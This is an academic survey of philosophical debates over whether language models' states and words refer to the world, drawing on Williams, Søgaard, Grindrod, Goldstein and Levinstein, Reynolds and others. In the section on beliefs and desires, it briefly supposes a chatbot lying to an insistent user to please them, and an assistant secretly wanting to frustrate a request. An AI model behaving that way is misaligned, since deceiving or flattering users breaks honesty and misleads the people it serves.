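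The other question is whether the model succeeds *because* its internal relations match the world. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. To apply the test to a language model, one has to know what counts as success for it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict text, because "Warsaw" is still the most probable next word.

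On Williams's view, training determines which task the model has. Like Shea, he takes success to be whatever outcome stabilised the behaviour in the past. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations, and fine-tuning can stabilise true answers. (The objection from raters' beliefs applies here too, since raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw".) His account is therefore an alternative to the informational condition in premise 3 more than to the condition about selection. It explains error much as teleosemantics does, applies to internal states, and gives Swamp LLM no content, because a model without a history has no standard of success. Combining structural correspondence with deployment functions could avoid that result, because present use would supply the standard.

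### What evidence would show exploitation

The word "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Williams proposes adjusting the geometry of one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjusting it to match the more common word pairs. If matching the real capitals helped the model more, this would be evidence that the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

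"Helped" has to mean better prediction for a pre-trained model and truer answers for a fine-tuned one. A pre-trained model could still pass. If a passage imitates someone who is bad at geography, the model might retrieve the real capital in an early layer, then shift to the wrong one in a later layer to predict the mistake. It might instead use word patterns in every layer, so the experiment is needed to find out which it does.

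Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest to running this test. As Williams reports, they used a probe to find how two models encoded latitude and longitude, then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the value that fitted its true location. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. But both models had only been pre-trained, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were in text, not whether they were true. They also did not adjust the activation's match with word patterns for comparison.

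Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks the evidence for structural reference is already good. Researchers can build a bilingual dictionary by lining up the vector spaces of two languages, without being given any translations, because "dog" has roughly the same position among English words as "Hund" has among German ones. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations within each language. But the spaces might line up because speakers of both languages use their words in similar patterns, and adding a second language does not break Harnad's circle, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. Søgaard also cites alignments between language models and image models or recordings of brain activity, which are stronger evidence because they involve more than text. He calls the result "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to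 some representation of the world and not necessarily to the world itself.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen start with words instead of internal states. Suppose Luke's only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence he read saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false, because "Peano" in his message refers to Peano and it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because a chain of earlier uses connects it to him, and a language model's training text also belongs to such chains. Philosophers call this view externalist because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind.

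The view explains how a model's sentence can be false, but it does not imply that anything in the model has malfunctioned. It also concerns the model's outputs rather than its internal states. Rhee accepts that a name can inherit its reference through a chain of use, but objects that the chain leaves the model's internal organisation unexplained. The name "Paris" has one history of use for the city in France and another for the town in Texas, and something inside the model has to select the right one for the context. If the activation at "Peano" also inherited the word's reference, then any part of a computer that stores the word would seem to refer to Peano too, including a file that no program ever opens.

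Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that in Saul Kripke's version of the theory, people who pick up a name must *intend* to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If language models cannot have such an intention, they cannot continue the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have intentions and suggest that a word's history may be enough for reference without them.

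Ostertag argues that history alone is not enough to determine what a word refers to, using Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. XYZ was never there when people on Earth used the word "water", so history can explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ. But oxygen was there every time, so history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because a chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction wants something different from one whose experiment depends on the exact mix of isotopes.

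An externalist can reply that human speakers had already settled what "water" refers to, however they did it, before any model learned the word, so a model only needs to pass that reference on. This reply depends entirely on transmission, and the issue there is whether a model can have the intention Kripke requires, which is to use a word with the same reference as the people it was learned from. The example is a stronger objection to the idea that causal history alone fixes reference, and teleosemanticists can agree with Ostertag on that point. They would add that people kept using "water" because the word helped them get something to drink, which oxygen alone would not have provided.

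### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept part of the externalist argument. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" could not be false, and people would have no way to check a machine-written biography except against competing interpretations. But they think the argument covers only a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". "Democracy" and "love" don't lead back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. A listener often has to work out whom the speaker means by "us" and "them".

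They then criticise externalism itself. On their internalist view, a word is an instruction to a mind, which interprets it using concepts and a model of the world. Following P. F. Strawson, they say that people refer by using words and that the words themselves don't refer. A language model lacks the cognitive systems that a human mind uses to interpret words, and it can't form communicative intentions, so neither the model nor its words refer. This is hard to reconcile with their wanting to call the model's false sentences false. They suggest that the characters a model simulates, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community, so that "electron" in a machine-written summary could be taken to refer to electrons.

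Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think that if it became as accurate and fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, obviously nothing of philosophical interest would follow. But an externalist can agree that this model's words would not refer, because no one had ever used the ants' marks to refer to anything. Its states would also fail to meet the teleosemantic conditions, because the trails were not shaped by the people and places they seem to describe. The case is a problem only for someone who thinks that fluent output is enough for reference.

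Their stronger objection is about intentions. If reference is something people do, the words in a letter refer only because somebody wrote them, and a chain of earlier uses can't replace the writer. Whether that is right depends on how far a word can refer without a writer's intention once a community has given it a use.

### Words with functions of their own

Grindrod rejects the claim that language models have mental states with content, but he thinks their outputs can be meaningful and draws on two theories of language to explain how.

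Gareth Evans described a name as belonging to a practice with producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it, while consumers rely on information from producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have absorbed the information that goes with a name and can apply it flexibly, for instance by working out whether a name in an unfamiliar sentence refers to a person or a place. This account allows for the sceptic's sense that models lack something, because they are not producers, and a community of consumers alone would have no practice to join.

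Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, partly to settle which of several people called "John" they mean. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that the conversation that follows might settle who is meant. If a model's next sentence mentions the Beatles, "John" probably referred to John Lennon.

He also uses Millikan's theory, which applies to words as well as to the internal states of frogs. Speakers keep reproducing a word because using it and responding to it in the usual way benefits both speaker and hearer. The word therefore has a function, and each new use descends from earlier ones. A declarative sentence's function is to give the hearer a true belief, so a false sentence fails to do this even if the speaker had nothing in mind. This account explains error better than one that appeals only to a causal chain.

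An ant that happens to trace "Lisbon" in the sand does not continue the word's lineage, because the word's usefulness to people plays no part in what the ant does. Grindrod thinks that usefulness does play a part when a language model produces the word, because training made the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use it. He denies this of a program that looks only at the previous word and prints the one that most often follows. The line between the two is hard to draw, since that program's statistics also exist because people found the words useful. He concedes that a word's function does not explain why a model produces it in the same way that it explains why a person does.

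On this account, selection still determines meaning, but it acts on words as they pass among people rather than on activations in training. A model could then refer to Lisbon in what it prints even if pre-training selected its states only for predicting text. If Swamp LLM produced "Tagus" by coincidence, the word, like the ant's, would not refer to anything. But if a user typed "Lisbon" and Swamp LLM repeated it because it was in the question, the word would have come from a person and could belong to the lineage.

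### Six positions

Søgaard classifies views about language models by whether they hold that a model grasps relations among words (such as that buying a car is buying a vehicle) and whether they hold that it refers to things and, if so, why. He finds sixteen logically possible combinations of answers. Others have defended five of them, and he adds a sixth.

| Position | Does a purely pre-trained model refer? | Does a fine-tuned chatbot refer? | Source of reference |
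|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | No | No | None |
| 2. Relations among words only | No | No | None |
| 3. Structure | Yes | Yes | A match between internal structure and the world |
| 4. Chains of use | Yes | Yes | Links to people's use of words |
| 5. Chatbots only | No | Yes | Human feedback |
| 6. Søgaard's hybrid | Yes | Yes | Internal structure and external causes |

Bender and Koller hold position 1, though Søgaard suspects they would accept position 2 if pressed. He places Baggio and Murphy at position 2. Mandelkern and Linzen hold position 4, and Grindrod's view of words is close to theirs. Williams falls between 3 and 5 because he requires both structure and a history of training, but allows that pre-training might be enough. Deployment functions don't have their own row. Like position 4, they depend on external causes, but these causes are users' purposes rather than chains of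 words.

Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière at position 5 on the basis of their 2023 text. This roughly fits their main argument, but they also allow pre-training to produce reference in limited domains such as board games. His objection resembles the one based on Lucky Pre-Training. If fine-tuning happened to change nothing, the chatbot would refer but the identical original model would not. He finds it absurd that people could download copies of both from the same website and only the copies of the chatbot would refer. Anyone who accepts the verdict on Swamp LLM already accepts that identical models can differ in whether they refer.

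He objects that position 4 makes understanding too easy. Suppose two models learn from the same text to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the name "Benny". They have the same links to human speakers, but the first seems to understand better. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, since they are arguing about reference rather than understanding, and Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

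Position 6 explains reference by both internal structure and chains of use. Søgaard suggests that the first is the more natural way to fix reference to colours, and the second to people. This is plausible, partly because we can learn so little about a person from their name, whereas colours have a rich pattern of similarities for a model's vectors to match. But if chains of use help to fix what "Peano" refers to, two identical models with different histories can differ in whether their outputs refer to him. Position 6 therefore implies, at least for names, the kind of result that Søgaard calls absurd in position 5.

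## What grounded states would show about understanding and belief

Even if an activation inside a language model refers to Canberra, the model may not believe anything about Canberra or understand what a capital is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept this, and say they are not claiming that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth and falsity. They think states that refer may be a crucial step towards understanding, agency and knowledge, but probably aren't enough for any of them.

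### From reference to belief

The edge-detecting cells in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example can represent an edge that isn't there. Some drawings make people see the outline of a white triangle where the paper is blank, and some cells in the visual cortex respond as if the outline were there. Someone who knows the outline is an illusion still has a state that represents an edge, though she believes there is none. So having content isn't enough to make a state a belief, even in a creature that has beliefs.

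Like a name, the activation at "Canberra" isn't true or false by itself, so it is further from a belief than the cell's firing is. Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether a model's activations refer to things and whether they have truth conditions, meaning that they can be true or false depending on how the world is.

A state with truth conditions is a belief only if it helps guide what its owner does, given what its owner wants. Many philosophers would add that it has to respond to evidence. Understanding requires something different. A pupil who has memorised that Canberra is the capital of Australia believes it, but she understands little about capitals if she can't say what happens there or what would change if the government moved. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a system has a mind, they mean whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions. The same words can also be used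 to ask whether the system is conscious, which is a different question.

### The controller objection

Wojciech Kryszak's comparison with a PID controller, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, suggests that the two teleosemantic conditions are too easy to meet. Another reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it.

A PID controller in an oven has more internal states than a thermometer. It sets the heating from the present error (how far the oven is below the chosen temperature), the sum of past errors, and the rate at which the error is changing. When the oven holds steady at the chosen 200 degrees, the present error is zero, but the oven still needs heat to replace what leaks through its walls. The sum of past errors keeps the heating on, so its size carries information about the leak, which no sensor measures.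 If engineers kept this part of the design because it compensates for leaks, the sum meets both teleosemantic conditions. It can also misrepresent the leak, because if the sensor stuck at 180 degrees, the sum would keep growing as though the oven were losing more and more heat.

We shouldn't conclude that the controller believes its oven leaks, because the sum of past errors only raises or lowers the heating. A cook with the same information could close the door properly, bake the bread for longer or complain to the manufacturer, depending on what she wanted and what else she believed.

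Teleosemantics doesn't say that representing something implies understanding it, so the objection doesn't refute the theory. But the objection does show how modest the theory's conclusion is, since an oven, like a language model, could have some internal states that refer to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly concede that Roomba robot vacuums may meet some of their conditions on representation to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a higher degree.

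Stegemann also claimed that no causal description fully explains understanding. If he is right, teleosemantics can't fully explain it, but neither can a causal description of nerve cells. Kryszak himself asked how the chemistry inside our skulls acquires meaning. Stegemann's claim therefore gives no reason to treat language models differently from brains, unless brains have some property that models lack.

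### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions on representation, drawn from different philosophical theories. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, take part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

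The condition about reasoning best distinguishes a model from a controller. One example is an experiment by Musker and Pavlick on words for artefacts. In one story, Jane needs to wipe up a spill, so someone attaches thick cloth to a long stick, and later John presses the cloth against another spill. A psychological theory predicts that people deciding whether to call the object a mop will consider why someone made it, but will give more weight to its physical structure and to what the user does with it. The researchers changed each of these details in turn so that it no longer suited a mop. Each change made GPT-4 less likely to call the object a mop, and structure and use mattered more than the reason it was made, much as they do for people. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of artefacts, and their only evidence was its answers.

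Evidence from inside a model is stronger. Researchers traced the steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing and found that, when it wrote poetry, features for rhyming words became active before it wrote the line leading up to them. They also found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, and a controller has nothing comparable to either process.

Other results count against the condition. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A", and GPT-4o could not solve simple variants of the well-known Cheryl's birthday logic puzzle. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. That may be true, but if defenders always gave this reply, no failure could count against their view. A state that guides the model under one phrasing but not another also looks less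 like a belief.

### Beliefs, desires and action

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that even a system that met all five conditions might have no beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. To desire something, on his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

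Suppose someone asks an assistant to arrange a visit to Australia's parliament, and it books a flight to Canberra. This could be because it wants to carry out the request and believes the parliament is in Canberra, or because it wants to frustrate the request and believes the parliament is in Sydney. Only a pattern of actions across many situations can favour one explanation over the other.

Interpretationism and representationalism differ on what such a pattern proves. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. According to representationalism, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right causal role. On both theories, a model whose behaviour was too disorganised would have no beliefs.

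A model doesn't need a body to have organised behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that much human action now takes place in text, and see no reason to deny beliefs to a person who could act only through text. They find some evidence of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. This may show a grasp of the other player's position, but it may also count against stable desires, since the earlier conversation changed how much the model was willing to give.

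Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user, but they mention three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and fine-tuning produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt.

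The first two seem minor. An employee's goals often come from someone else too, and a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. Not every agent starts afresh, either. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, notes that coding tools can save information that later sessions load.

The complication about shallow tendencies is more serious, because small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently. For example, a chatbot might answer "Canberra" to a neutral question about Australia's capital but "Sydney" to a user who insists on it. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies that can be applied to this case. Perhaps each conversation produces a different agent, and the second agent really believes that Sydney is the capital. Or perhaps a single agent believes throughout that the capital is Canberra, and lies to the second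 user to please them. Looking inside the model could help decide between them. If the state that encodes Canberra were still active and affecting other parts of the output while the model printed "Sydney", the second reply would be more plausible.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for representation strong and the evidence for belief and desire inconclusive. They think the question is easier for representationalists to settle because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states, though researchers still have much to learn about what those states do.

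### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a model's words and discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, according to which language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and merely pass on human culture, as libraries and photocopiers do. On this view, any meaning in a model's words must come from words that people wrote. A photocopied "Shakespeare", for example, refers to the poet even if the page fell into the copier by accident.

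New sentences seem to be a problem for this view, since nobody wrote them. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a simple program that takes a human sentence about Shakespeare's birth, swaps in another name at random and prints "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it has meaning because the program copied its words from people and preserved the structure of a sentence that made sense. A program that drew single words at random might eventually print the same string by luck, but the string as a whole would then mean nothing. Language models are more like the first program, since their output makes sense because their training text does, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

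This defence doesn't work for names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror and died in the reaction that ended it. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no human writer had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. The picture didn't exist during training, so nobody can have referred to it before. (It is itself made of text, however, so it is a weaker example of reference to the world outside language.)

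If these names refer, and models have no intentions of their own, the reference has to come from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald reject four suggestions:

- Fine-tuning can't be the source, because they expect that models without it could coin names well enough too.
- The makers' intentions would give odd results. The same model's new names would refer if one team built it as a chatbot, but not if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
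- The user's intentions can't be essential, since a random program might happen to generate the same prompt.
- Readers' intentions explain too much. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

On a standard theory due to Saul Kripke, anyone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. The simplest explanation of the new names is then that models have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye instead argue that what models write has no meaning because models lack intentions. Which argument one accepts depends on whether one is more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone or that models have no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a compromise,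 on which most of what a model writes has meaning but its new names do not.

They think that interpretationism makes it easier to accept that models have intentions. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may then say that Lu teaches students, does research and reads French. Anyone can predict this by assuming that the model believes what it was told, but predicting it from the model's weights is extremely hard. Interpretationists deny that the early chatbot ELIZA has beliefs because, although it might convince someone for an hour, treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better.

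Teleosemantics offers another explanation of the new names. If training gave some weights the function of tracking whichever person a passage is about, the activation behind "Marion Starlight" could have the derived function of tracking Robespierre, much as the chameleon's new colour has a derived function. The name would then get its reference from the activation. The description in the model's text doesn't settle by itself whom the name refers to, because much of it also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him. A probe could test which of the two men the activation carried information about when the model wrote the name.

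This explanation requires only an internal state that connects the name to a person and causes the model to keep using the name for that person, not a full intention. Such a state does part of what an intention does, so someone with an undemanding view of intentions might say that the model has one.

### Understanding without states about the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can also understand without being directed at the world. So although the paper holds that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, it does not conclude that models understand nothing.

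Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network first memorised its training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds by moving round it. It later dropped the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz call discovering a compact method like this "principled understanding". They distinguish it from understanding the state of the world, which involves keeping track of facts that could have been otherwise. The network seems to have acquired the first kind of understanding without the second.

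The claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more ambitious, because it concerns competence relevant to the world. A model whose states track only what plumbers believe about taps could explain why a tap drips, predict what a worn washer will do and suggest a repair for an unusual design, as long as the plumbers are right. If understanding taps consists in these abilities, the model understands taps. But someone who can recite what chemists once believed about phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, understands a theory rather than fire. If the plumbers were all wrong, the model would be in the same position, and it is hard to see how its states could count as mistaken when they matched the plumbers' beliefs exactly.

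Whether understanding requires states about the world depends partly on whether it requires the ability to be wrong about the world. If understanding doesn't require that ability, critics can't conclude that language models understand nothing just because the teleosemantic argument fails.

### Truth-tracking and correction

Reynolds does not dispute that some of a model's states may refer, but he argues that reference doesn't guarantee corrective control, his term for a system's ability to detect and repair new mistakes. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated laboratory instrument or from a text-only model that has learned what such reports look like. However, checks on the sample can reveal an error only in the laboratory.

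According to Reynolds, corrective control requires five things:

1. Changes in the relevant facts reach the system.
2. The system can register a mismatch between those facts and its output.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the error it is meant to catch.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The response can improve the output in time.

He imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the thermometer's readings drift. If the people in charge ignore every alert, the arrangement has the first four features but lacks the fifth. He uses "arrangement" to mean everything that can affect the result, which for a language model may include a search tool, a code interpreter or a human reviewer.

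A text-only model benefits from corrections that people made before its training. If scientists replaced a bad measurement and later textbooks printed the better one, the model may learn the better one. But once training ends, a new discovery can't affect the model's answers unless someone trains it further or includes the discovery in its input. Similarly, a program can correct a model's arithmetic during training, but the model still can't tell whether today's sales figure is right.

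This difference also matters to belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we can believe only what we are able to give up when we have strong evidence against it. A trained model's weights don't change during a conversation, which seems to imply that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its prompt, since new information changes its activations. On Helton's premises, it might therefore have active beliefs but no standing beliefs stored in its weights. The active beliefs would be short-lived. Reynolds notes that a correction in an ordinary chat may last only until the chat ends, and that it helps no other user.

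Reynolds also predicts which additions should help with which tasks. Access to medical guidelines should improve answers about what the guidelines recommend more than answers about a particular patient's current condition, because the latter require a measurement. He proposes an experiment to test this but has so far tried his method of analysis only on simulated data. His point about reference doesn't depend on the result, since a model with no way to receive new facts could still have states that refer.

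### Contents unlike human concepts

To say what a model believes, we have to put the content of the belief into human words. This may not always be possible if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, a model's states can have contents that match no human concept.

Suppose training kept an activation because it tracked the city where a country's government sits. That city is usually the capital, so a probe trained on a list of capitals would succeed, and researchers might label the activation "capital". The model would answer "The Hague" for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam. The activation would be correct, because it represents the seat of government, but anyone who trusted the label would say that the model falsely believes The Hague is the capital.

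"Seat of government" is at least a human concept. If a state grouped things in a way that no language has a word for, any report of its content would be approximate, like saying that a frog thinks there is a fly. Interpretationists can accept approximate reports that predict behaviour well. Representationalists would consider such a report strictly false, although the system may have a different belief that people can't easily express.

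Probes are poorly suited to finding unfamiliar contents, because researchers choose the labels in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein mention sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features without labelled data. They are more likely to reveal unfamiliar contents, but people still have to describe each feature and may pick the nearest word they know. A better check is to find cases like that of the Netherlands, where the familiar description and a rival description lead to different predictions.

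### Consciousness and moral status

Neuroscientists discovered edge-detecting cells by recording from anaesthetised cats, which were presumably not conscious of anything. If those cells represented edges, as teleosemantics implies, then a state can have content without experience. Belief may not require consciousness either. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism attributes beliefs based on patterns in behaviour, so a system could have beliefs without being conscious or sentient. They are sceptical of views that ascribe consciousness to language models.

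Some philosophers think that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. On David Rosenthal's account, for example, colour experiences resemble one another in a pattern that matches the similarities among colours. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that language models may meet this condition, since their activations for colour words show a similar pattern. But theories of this kind usually explain experience by a special sort of content, and a state could refer to the colour red without having that sort of content.

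Whether a model has moral status depends on more than whether its internal states refer to the world. On one view, a being can be harmed if its desires can go unsatisfied, which is one reason Goldstein and Levinstein care whether models have desires. They add that more may be necessary, such as full consciousness. A state that refers to toothache is not a pain or a desire to avoid toothache, even if training selected that state for tracking toothache.
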